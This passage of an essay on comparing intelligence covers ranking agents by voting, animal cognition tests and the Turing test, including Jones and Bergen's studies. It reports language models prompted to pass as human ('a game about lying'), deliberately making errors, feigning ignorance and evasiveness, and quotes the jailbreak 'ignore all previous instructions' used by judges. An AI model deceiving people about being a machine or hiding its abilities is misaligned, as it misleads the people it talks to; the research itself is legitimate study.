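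Simple majority voting can't always rank agents, because its results can form a cycle, as they did with the three dice. If one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, any rule that meets certain reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet those conditions without a dictator, and Alexander uses them.

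His rule relies on an ultrafilter, which decides which groups of environments are large enough to win a vote. Whenever the environments are divided into two groups, exactly one wins. If a group wins, so does any larger group that contains it. If two groups win, so does the group of environments they share. This makes circles impossible, because if A beats B in one winning group and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two groups share, and those environments are also enough to win.

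Alexander's method avoids choosing weights but requires choosing an ultrafilter. If the environments are numbered, some ultrafilters make the even-numbered ones decisive and others make the odd-numbered ones decisive. An agent that does better than its rival in every even-numbered environment and worse in every odd-numbered one is therefore more intelligent under some ultrafilters and less intelligent under others. Alexander accepts this and suggests that the choice could reflect, for example, how much risk people are willing to take.

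Nobody could use the method in practice, because mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but can't give a concrete example of one. Alexander also proves that the method has a strange consequence for an agent that copies A if its first observation is an even number and copies B if it is odd. The method gets a consistent order by ignoring half of what this agent can do, so it always ranks the agent exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B, however different the two are.

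### The same test for people and a program

Also in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same test, based on ideas similar to those behind universal intelligence. According to Legg and Veness, the test environments had only three, six or nine states that a player could be in, with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved from state to state along a fixed, randomly chosen path. The team estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program.

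The people did no better than Q-learning, a program that only fills in and corrects a table. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments suited algorithms better than humans, because the patterns in them were simple and random. They also object that the test is far from measuring universal intelligence, since the experimenters used a small family of environments instead of sampling from all those a universal machine can produce.

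Hardly anyone would conclude that Q-learning's table of numbers is as intelligent as a person. The people in the trial could presumably read a map, guess what a stranger wanted and use what they knew about one game to learn another, but these abilities would not have helped them much on the test. If the result counts against the test, it is because people already had a firm opinion about how humans compare with Q-learning. They would have no such opinion about a creature from another planet, so they would find it much harder to tell whether a surprising score reflected the creature's abilities or a fault in the test.

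## What experiments with animals show about human judgement

Researchers who study animals often have to decide whether a low score reflects the animal's ability or a flaw in the test. They can't rely on their existing opinion of how clever a gibbon or a fish is, because that opinion is what they want to check. But they can give the same species a different test, and doing so has overturned several low opinions of animals.

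### Gibbons and strings

In a string-pulling test, an experimenter ties food to a string and puts it out of the animal's reach. In harder versions, only one of several strings leads to the food, so the animal has to trace the right string before it pulls. Gibbons, small apes from the forests of Asia, did so badly on such tests that some scientists thought them less intelligent than other apes.

In 1967 the primatologist Benjamin Beck blamed the set-up. Gibbons spend most of their lives in trees and swing from branches by their long, hooked fingers. Their hands are bad at picking up thin things from a flat surface, where experimenters had laid the strings. When Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problems.

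Beck's result is convincing because he only made the strings easier to hold. The gibbons still had to work out which string led to the food. He showed that their earlier failures were no evidence that gibbons are less intelligent than chimpanzees, though he didn't show that the two are equally intelligent.

### The mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, review the method, which originally went like this:

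1. A chimpanzee spends ten days with a mirror. At first it treats the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later it uses the mirror to groom parts of its body that it can't otherwise see.
2. An experimenter anaesthetises the chimpanzee and puts a red dye, which it can't smell or feel, above one eye and on the top of the opposite ear.
3. When the chimpanzee has woken up, observers count how often it touches the marks without a mirror.
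4. They bring back the mirror and count again.

An animal passes the mirror test if it touches the marks on its face more often when it can see them in the mirror. Chimpanzees passed and macaque monkeys did not. Some critics suggested that the chimpanzees touched their faces more at the end only because the anaesthetic used during marking was wearing off. Experimenters can check this by comparing how often the animals touch marked and unmarked parts of the face, since recovery from an anaesthetic should affect both.

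Gallup treated passing the mark test as a sign of self-awareness. A failure is harder to interpret, because besides connecting the reflection with its own body, an animal has to look at the mirror, notice the mark, care about it and be able to reach it. Even humans don't always pass. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 65 per cent of infants pass by the age of 18 months. In a study of children in rural Kenya, cited in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, only 2 out of 82 passed, and it would be absurd to conclude that the other 80 were not aware of themselves.

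### A larger mirror for elephants

In an early experiment, researchers showed two Asian elephants a fairly small mirror that they couldn't reach with their trunks, and neither elephant passed the mark test. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that elephants need a large mirror whose surface they can explore. They built one almost two and a half metres square, strong enough for an elephant to handle, and put it in a yard at the Bronx Zoo in New York.

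Three female elephants, Happy, Maxine and Patty, used the yard. Maxine and Patty tried to climb the wall to look behind the mirror. All three made unusual, repeated movements in front of it, and Maxine once used her trunk to pull her ear towards the glass. Keepers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and a cross in almost identical but invisible paint on the other. If the elephants could feel or smell the paint, they should have touched both crosses.

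Happy touched her head 12 times while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. Every touch was on or near the white cross, and none was near the invisible one. Maxine and Patty touched neither mark. When the keepers marked Happy again on later days, she ignored the mark. If Plotnik and colleagues had seen only those later sessions, they would have reported that all three elephants failed.

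They suggest that the elephants lost interest in the paint, since elephants throw dust and mud over themselves and may not care about a small spot. This is plausible, but a similar explanation could excuse almost any failure. It's also unclear why Happy succeeded, because her mirror was both larger and closer than the one in the early experiment, and she was a different elephant. Beck's change to the strings leaves much less doubt about why his gibbons succeeded.

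In 2006 Gallup called the evidence for self-recognition in elephants "compelling", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *But do they all think they're fat?*. In *Self-Recognition in Animals* (2020), Gallup and Anderson accepted the evidence only for humans and some great apes. The stricter standard is reasonable for a claim about a whole species, since one elephant passed on one day. But the experiment was enough to show that the early failures were weak evidence against self-recognition in elephants.

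Elephants can also show without a mirror that they know something about their bodies. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, asked elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to an experimenter. The elephants couldn't pass the stick while their weight held down the mat. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where stepping off was unnecessary.

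### Scent in place of a mirror

Dogs don't pass the mark test, though they can use a mirror to find food. Because they rely heavily on smell, Alexandra Horowitz gave them a scent version of the test in *Smelling themselves* (2017). She put small tins with holes in their lids in front of 36 dogs. One tin held the dog's own urine, and another held its urine with an added odour in place of the paint. Horowitz expected a dog that recognised its own smell to investigate the altered smell for longer.

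The added odour in Horowitz's first experiment came from a piece of diseased spleen. The dogs sniffed the altered urine for longer than the plain urine, but not for significantly longer than the spleen alone, so they may just have found spleen interesting. Horowitz then ran a second experiment with 12 dogs, using anise oil instead. These dogs sniffed the urine with anise for longer than they sniffed either urine or anise alone, which an interest in anise can't explain.

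The dogs may still not have recognised the smell as their own. They may have reacted only because a familiar smell had changed. To test this, Horowitz proposes comparing a dog's reaction to its own altered urine with its reaction to altered urine from a dog it lives with. If it found both equally interesting, a change in any familiar smell would be enough to explain her results. In 2018, Gallup and Anderson also objected that a dog that recognised its own altered smell should have gone on to sniff itself, and Horowitz reported no such behaviour. Cazzolla Gatti quotes their objection in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*.

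Horowitz's test suits dogs much better than a mirror does, but it may not measure the same thing. Beck could change the height of the strings without changing his puzzle, but Horowitz lost part of the original test when she moved it from sight to smell, because a mirror image moves with the animal and urine in a tin does not.

### The fish that passed

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues put ten of them in tanks with mirrors. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but the attacks died away within a week. For several days these fish also swam upside down and did other odd things in front of the mirror that they never did when they saw another fish through glass.

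The researchers then injected a small brown mark under the throat skin of four wrasse, where it looked like a parasite. Many fish scrape themselves against rocks or sand to get rid of parasites. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None of them did this when the mirror was covered or when the mark was transparent.

Kohda's team considered three ways to interpret the scraping. It might not count as passing the mirror test, the fish might have passed and be self-aware, or they might have passed without being self-aware. The team preferred the third interpretation because they thought a fish could treat the body in the mirror as its own without having any wider idea of itself. They added that if passing doesn't show self-awareness in a fish, it doesn't show it in any other animal either.

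In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a reply published alongside the study, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) objects that the fish could probably feel the injected mark. Macaques fail the test when they can only see the mark, but some have used a mirror to groom around implants in their heads, which they could also feel. De Waal also points out that scraping is a fixed habit of many fish, whereas apes use mirrors in many ways. Chimpanzees have inspected their teeth in the reflection from his sunglasses. This is good evidence that doesn't depend on the mark test, and it gives us an unprejudiced reason to take a chimpanzee's pass more seriously than a wrasse's.

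De Waal also thinks self-awareness comes in layers, rather than being something an animal either has or lacks. Every animal needs some sense of its own body. A monkey, for example, must judge whether a branch will hold its weight. He places the wrasse near monkeys, which don't recognise themselves in their reflections but don't treat them as strangers either.

The wrasse team answered many of the objections with new experiments. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, reported that:

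- all 14 new fish with the usual brown mark scraped their throats in front of a mirror, and none did so without one;
- six of these fish also received blue and green marks, and never scraped at them;
- six other fish with a deeper injection scraped equally often with and without a mirror;
- six marked fish that could see another marked fish through glass did not scrape.

The deeper injections suggest that the usual mark isn't irritating enough to make a fish scrape. De Waal could reply that a faint sensation might still matter when the fish also sees something like a parasite. But the fish in neighbouring tanks had the same sensation and saw the same kind of mark, and they didn't scrape. It seems to matter that the reflection moves as the wrasse does. The wrasse therefore probably links the reflection with its own body, which is much more than most people expected of a fish. Counting scrapes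 can't show whether it also thinks of itself as an individual.

If a wrasse ignores a green mark but scrapes at a brown one, an elephant might ignore white paint for a similar reason. Researchers who tested wrasse only with green marks could easily have concluded that the fish can't recognise themselves.

The team's latest claim is less convincing. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, and six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. The researchers infer that the fish were self-aware before they saw a mirror, because they think learning would have taken longer. But animals can learn some things very quickly, and a rat may avoid a food for good after one bout of sickness. The team got a similar result in 2022, with five of nine fish, and expected sceptics to use it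 as evidence against self-recognition, since Gallup and Anderson think an animal new to mirrors shouldn't pass the test. Researchers should agree beforehand on what a quick pass would mean if they want it to count for either side.

Scientists still use the mark test and disagree about it. In May 2026, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues reported in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* that one of four belugas had passed one of its mark tests. They describe the test as evidence of a high level of self-awareness and list the wrasse among the species that have provided such evidence "to some extent".

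### The ladder of nature

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that psychologists were using the *scala naturae* in place of evolutionary history. This old picture, which many people share, puts animals on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then reptiles, birds, rats, cats and monkeys, and humans at the top. Experimenters would test a fish, a rat and a monkey, find that the scores rose in that order, and treat the result as a record of how intelligence had evolved.

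However, monkeys are not descended from rats, or rats from goldfish. All three share common ancestors, and each lineage has been changing since it split from the others. Goldfish may have lost abilities that their ancestors had, or gained some that no ancestor of ours had. Hodos and Campbell wanted researchers to work from the family tree and choose species from which they could learn about a particular line of descent.

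This is a strong objection to treating a ranking as history, but like Kelly's argument from evolution, it doesn't show that living animals can't be ranked. To find out whether they can, we have to look at how well they perform and why.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He proposed assuming that there was none until evidence showed otherwise, which makes it a null hypothesis. He knew that some species do better than others on many tests, but he thought experimenters hadn't ruled out differences in what the animals can perceive, how much they want the reward or how they can move. He made an exception for humans because of language.

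Experiments on reversal learning show why an animal's failure in a test may not mean that it lacks an ability. An animal learns that one of two colours brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which colour does. Rats make fewer mistakes with each switch. Fish did not improve in early experiments, and the psychologist M. E. Bitterman thought they might lack an ability that rats have. In later experiments, goldfish also improved under some conditions.

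Bitterman dealt with such problems sensibly, by varying the suspected cause. Nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but an experimenter can test fish at many levels of hunger. If they don't improve at any level, hunger isn't the reason. However, a defender of Macphail's hypothesis could always suggest another factor that nobody has varied yet, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. The lack of a proven difference also doesn't prove that all these animals are equally intelligent.

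It is also hard to say where perception ends and intelligence begins. A chess master sees a threat that a beginner with equally good eyesight misses. If a monkey notices which feature of a puzzle matters and a pigeon doesn't, we could call this a difference in perception or in intelligence, because noticing what matters is a large part of solving problems.

The best evidence against Macphail comes from species that do better than others on many different tasks. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on primates and found that great apes generally did better than other primates. Clumsy hands might explain failure on a task with strings, but they are unlikely to explain poor results across many kinds of tests. But a more general handicap, such as fear of people, may make an animal do badly on every test.

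### Whether abilities rise and fall together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have doubts about a single score partly because they expect different abilities to be only weakly linked across species. Psychologists have studied such links in humans for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores.

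Researchers have also reported a general factor within other species, including mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) add pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Such factors explain between 30 and 60 per cent of the variation in animal studies, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*. Although these figures look comparable to the human one, they can be misleading when there are only a few tests.

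Suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With *n* tests, the largest single component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The first component accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in four tests even when they are uncorrelated, because it can always account for one whole test. If the correlation between tests (*r*) is 0.185, it accounts for about 39 per cent. With ten tests, the correlation would have to be about 0.33 for the component to account for 40 per cent.

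I chose 0.185 for a reason.

In a 2020 meta-analysis of 555 correlations between animals' abilities, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found that the average correlation was low. At that average, animals' scores on one test account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in their scores on another. Poirier and colleagues concluded that the support for general intelligence in animals is fairly weak.

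Even a strong general factor may not measure intelligence. If every test in a set rewards the same kind of learning, the scores will correlate because the tests are alike. A bold or hungry animal may also do better on every test. A 2024 study of dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, found a common factor but calls it "presently only a statistical construct", pending further evidence of what it measures.

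A general factor within each species wouldn't be enough to rank the species. Suppose three squirrels score 7, 8 and 9 for memory and 3, 4 and 5 for following instructions, while three dogs score 3, 4 and 5 for memory and 7, 8 and 9 for following instructions. Within each species, the animal with the better memory is always better at following instructions. But across all six animals, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.7, and which species ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each ability is given.

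Deaner's results suggest that primate species differ in something fairly general. But *General Intelligence in Another Primate* points out that a pattern across species may not have the same cause as *g* in humans. Rankings of closely related animals on varied tests are therefore more believable than a single ranking of all animals, but neither gives us a scale for a mind from outside the evolutionary family tree.

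### Minds with less in common with ours

People did not need a neutral standpoint to correct their mistakes about animals. Beck looked at how gibbons use their hands, and Horowitz started from what dogs do on a walk. The wrasse team knew what parasites look like to a fish that eats them. These researchers knew enough about each animal's ordinary life to suspect that a test was unsuitable, and enough about its wants to design another.

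These cases don't show how often animals fail because the test is bad, because we learn that a test was bad when somebody finds a better one, and we can't count the bad tests that nobody has noticed. Some failures also remain after many attempts to explain them away. De Waal has worked extensively with monkeys and has never seen one spontaneously inspect itself in a mirror, although monkeys can use mirrors to find hidden food.

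We would find it harder to notice a bad test for a mind that shared no ancestry, body or needs with us. Even an octopus, whose ancestors parted from ours more than 500 million years ago, has eyes, arms and an appetite, so a diver can offer it something and see whether the octopus takes it. With a more alien mind, we could still vary the test and watch what happened, much as testers do with AI systems. But if it ignored every puzzle we gave it, we might not know whether the puzzles were too hard, whether it could perceive them, or whether we had offered it anything it wanted.

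## The Turing test and machines that must seem not to be machines

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. His test needs no definition of thinking and no knowledge of what happens inside the machine, but it uses human beings as the standard.

### The imitation game

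*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks about hair, for example, the man may describe a woman's haircut. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

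Later researchers usually have a person and a machine both claim to be human, and count the machine as passing if judges do no better than they would by guessing. Turing himself predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often quote this figure, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a forecast and not the criterion for passing.

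Typing keeps voices and bodies out of the game, and Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human. But the conversation itself can still reveal a machine, as a sample exchange in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* suggests. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the imagined machine waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621.

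The correct answer is 105721. A person would get 105621 by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. Turing doesn't remark on the mistake there, but later in the paper he says a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

### The objection Turing raised himself

To pass the Turing test, a machine that can add instantly has to hide that ability, along with anything else it does much better than people or just differently. A machine that thought well in its own way and did not try to hide it would therefore probably fail.

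Turing himself raises the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He compares this to a man pretending to be a machine, who would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing calls the objection very strong, but replies that it needn't trouble us if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game well.

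This reply defends only the claim that any machine that passes the test can think. The objection is to the claim that any machine that can think will pass, which Turing does not defend. Similarly, swimming the English Channel proves that someone can swim, but most swimmers would fail if they tried it.

The unfairness is easier to see when humans are not the standard. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a paper from May 2026, sets up a version of the game in which a language model questions another agent and decides whether that agent is a model of its own type. The other agent has to imitate that type. A person playing the imitator would probably lose quickly, but nobody would conclude that the person couldn't think. An intelligence unlike ours, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a strange intelligence, would be at the same disadvantage in Turing's game.

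### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French agrees with Turing that anything that passed the test would be intelligent. But he thinks only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass, which would make the test nearly useless for studying intelligence in general.

French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail. Thrown pebbles move through the air and balloons stay up, but the philosophers don't count either as flying. They agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens, however long they watch and whatever experiments they try. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers admit that failing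 doesn't prove a machine can't fly, so the test can only identify flying machines that perfectly imitate seagulls.

To show how an interrogator could expose a machine, French uses what he calls subcognitive questions, which probe the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. One method relies on the fact that people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog":

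1. On the day before the test, the interrogator shows a group of people a series of words and non-words, and records how long they take on average to recognise each word.
2. During the test, she gives the same task to the person and the machine.
3. She picks as human the candidate whose times are closer to the averages.

French expects critics to complain that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. He therefore offers questions that look more ordinary, such as asking people to rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. The name suggests "ugly", but also "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits the bear much better than the film star. He would also ask people to rate dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people who have seen children play in a pile of them will make the connection.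 French argues that nobody could separate questions like these from the rest of a conversation, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations.

A machine might pick up these associations from text. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Peter Turney used a simple program that measures how often words occur together in a large collection of text, and claimed that a computer without a body could answer French's questions. French and Labiouse, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, then compared such a program with people. The people rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, while the program rated them as most like children, followed by computers, cats and telephones.

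This is good evidence against Turney's program but weak evidence about large language models, which learn much more from text than which words occur together. A new trial would need new questions, because French's examples have been in print since 1990 and a model's training data may include them.

French's scoring method also has a weakness, in that it favors the candidate whose answers are closest to the average. Suppose people on average rate "Flugly" 8 as a bear's name and 2 as a film star's. If a human candidate with unusual tastes answers 7 and 4, and the machine answers 8 and 2, French's interrogator would take the machine for the human. Nobody shares the average opinion about everything, so a machine that could predict the averages would seem more human than any particular person. French's case therefore depends on his claim that no machine could learn the averages without living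 a human life.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, goes further and says that subcognitive questions can reveal even physical differences between the candidates. But he requires a "rigorously administered" test, and most judges in actual trials were not that systematic.

### Block's table of answers

French and Turing both accept that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) disputes this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines that programmers write down every possible conversation of, say, one hour in which one party talks like a sensible person, and store them all in a machine. When the judge types "Hello", the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with "Hello" and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line,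 until the hour is up.

The machine would answer as an intelligent person would, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up. He concludes that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. If he is right, even a perfect score on a test of fixed length can't prove that a machine is intelligent.

Nobody could build the table. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and made 20 remarks, the programmers would need about 10^60 replies, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a view of what intelligence is. This is fair, but it limits how much we can learn from the example about real machines. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be using such a table, so it must be working out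 its replies in some other way, and we can't tell from the test how it does so.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, so there is no need to appeal to its inner workings. If the programmers finished the table in June, the machine couldn't discuss anything unexpected that happened in July. Block could reply that his judges only have an hour and may never ask about the news. But the objection suggests that a test is more convincing if judges can bring up things nobody could have prepared for.

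### Why copying weakens the evidence

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that if we met aliens who had built a complex society and talked about their lives, we should assume they were conscious unless we had a special reason not to. Otherwise, we would have to believe that humans were remarkably lucky to be conscious when others who behaved in equally sophisticated ways were not.

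They don't extend this assumption to machines designed to copy the outward signs of human consciousness. A harmless hoverfly has a wasp's yellow and black stripes because predators avoid wasps. Once we know this, the stripes are no longer a reason to expect a sting. In the same way, if engineers have trained a machine to sound like a person with feelings, the training may be enough to explain why it sounds like one.

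Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose we start by giving an unfamiliar being a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If it is an alien, we might think it would talk about feelings with a probability of 0.8 if it were conscious and 0.1 if it weren't. Hearing it do so would raise the probability that it was conscious to about 89 per cent. But if engineers have made a machine talk about feelings with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is conscious, hearing it do so leaves the probability at 50 per cent. The machine's talk is therefore poor evidence either way, and the machine could still be conscious.

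On the opposing side, *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a machine matched a person on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to call one conscious and not the other. But a thing's history is also evidence about it. A shopkeeper who can't see any difference between two banknotes may still refuse one if he learns it came from a forger's house. The argument also applies only to perfect imitation, and a few minutes of typed conversation test far less than every empirical measure.

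Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument is stronger when applied to consciousness than to ability. A machine may be able to imitate sadness without being sad, but it can't reliably imitate correct answers to new sums without having some way to do sums. If a machine in a Turing test follows a complicated joke and adds to it, we have learned something about what it can do, even if its makers designed it to imitate people.

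### Early contests

The first programs to fool people in conversation did so by playing characters whose odd replies seemed natural. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, as some psychotherapists do. In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby's program PARRY played a paranoid patient. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program that claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced about a third of the judges at a London contest that it was human. The judges could blame any mistakes on the boy's age and English.

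Most of these programs did not compete against a human in the same conversation. When researchers later tested early language models in the three-party game, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first released in 2025) reports the fullest test of the three-party game so far. The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom another judge had to identify.

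In each game, the judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time. Nobody could send more than one message before getting a reply, and the program delayed the machine's messages according to their length so that they wouldn't seem too fast. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was human. Half the games ended with eight messages or fewer. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

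They gave each language model a prompt, which is written instructions that it reads before the conversation. The basic prompt told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also contained recent news, the rules of the game and facts that the participants would know, such as their pay. The persona prompt also told the model to play a shy young person who knew about internet culture and used slang. The results were as follows, where 50 per cent is the rate expected if judges guessed.

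| Machine | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, so they were not just guessing. They also identified ELIZA as a machine most of the time, so they were paying enough attention to spot a crude one.

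The judge had to choose one human in each game, so every time a machine succeeded, the judge mistook a real person for a machine. This happened in 479 games, or about 47 per cent. The people mistaken for machines were mostly students and paid volunteers who were trying to show that they were human.

### With and without a persona

GPT-4.5 did twice as well in the Turing test when its prompt told it to pretend to be a shy teenager as it did without that persona. Nobody retrained it between games, so the extra paragraph of instructions can't have given it new knowledge of arithmetic, history or human nature. The instructions changed only how it behaved, so the test doesn't measure intelligence directly.

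The basic prompt had already asked the model to seem human, so the lack of a goal doesn't explain its failure. Jones and Bergen suggest that these models couldn't easily work out which behaviour would look human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the persona models won by making mistakes as people do, not by showing what they knew, and Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The persona prompt told the models how to seem human, a problem that Turing's imagined machine solved by getting its sum wrong.

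Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a prompt undermines the model's pass. They point out that any program needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They also say a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

This last argument is not convincing. If judges rely on superficial signs of being human, a machine that shows those signs better can beat a real person, who might not use slang or make typing errors. Jones and Bergen also chose their persona prompt because it did best in an earlier comparison of five prompts and seven models, whereas the people had no coaching. They acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

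### What judges asked and what worked

Turing expected interrogators to ask about poetry, chess and arithmetic, but only 12 per cent of the games in Jones and Bergen's study included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other party's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked whether they were talking to a human.

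The most successful judges said something strange, such as a string of nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that may make a model abandon its role. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least successful strategies. Models are trained on many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and can produce another on request. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried nonsense or jailbreaks, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

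When judges explained their choices, they mentioned writing style most often, in 27 per cent of cases. They were more accurate when they noticed how directly a witness answered a question, or decided that a witness was human because of something the witness didn't know. One judge wrote that a witness hadn't known "something that any AI should know". Being well informed may therefore put a person at a disadvantage in the game, and a machine that knows a lot has to pretend to be ignorant.

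Some judges even chose ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern chatbot would never be so sarcastic or rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well each party matches the judge's ideas about humans and machines. The result could therefore change as people learn what chatbots are like, even if the machine stays the same. In this study, however, judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate.

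### Longer tests and a test in Finnish

Because five minutes is a short time to judge a mind, Jones and Bergen ran another study in which 205 participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each, typically exchanging about 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa and ELIZA each did about ten percentage points worse than they had with Prolific participants in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little. But judges were still no better than chance at telling either language model from a person. Jones and Bergen didn't include models without a persona, so we don't know whether the longer games would have widened or narrowed the gap between the two prompts.

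*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports on games that researchers in Finland ran in May 2026, which lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge chose their own questions and saw another participant's answer beside one from GPT-5.2. The researchers registered a prediction in advance that a model would do worse in Finnish than in English, because it would have been trained on much less Finnish text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language.

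Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count, so the model passed by the researchers' own standard. But 36 games is a small sample, and the result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time in a larger sample. Judges asked an average of only about five questions each. The games took much longer than Jones and Bergen's but contained only about as many exchanges as the five-minute games and fewer than the 15-minute ones.

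The judges relied heavily on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and it often misled them. In the 23 rounds where they used this clue, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked the human and the model what advice they would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other was vaguer but used a slangy verb. The judge took the slangy answer to be the human's, but it came from the model. Judges did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models or paid attention to personal memories and tastes.

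Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for its persona. The suggested prompt instructed the model to try to seem like an ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one. It recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and evasive answers, and discouraged balanced arguments, lists and understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

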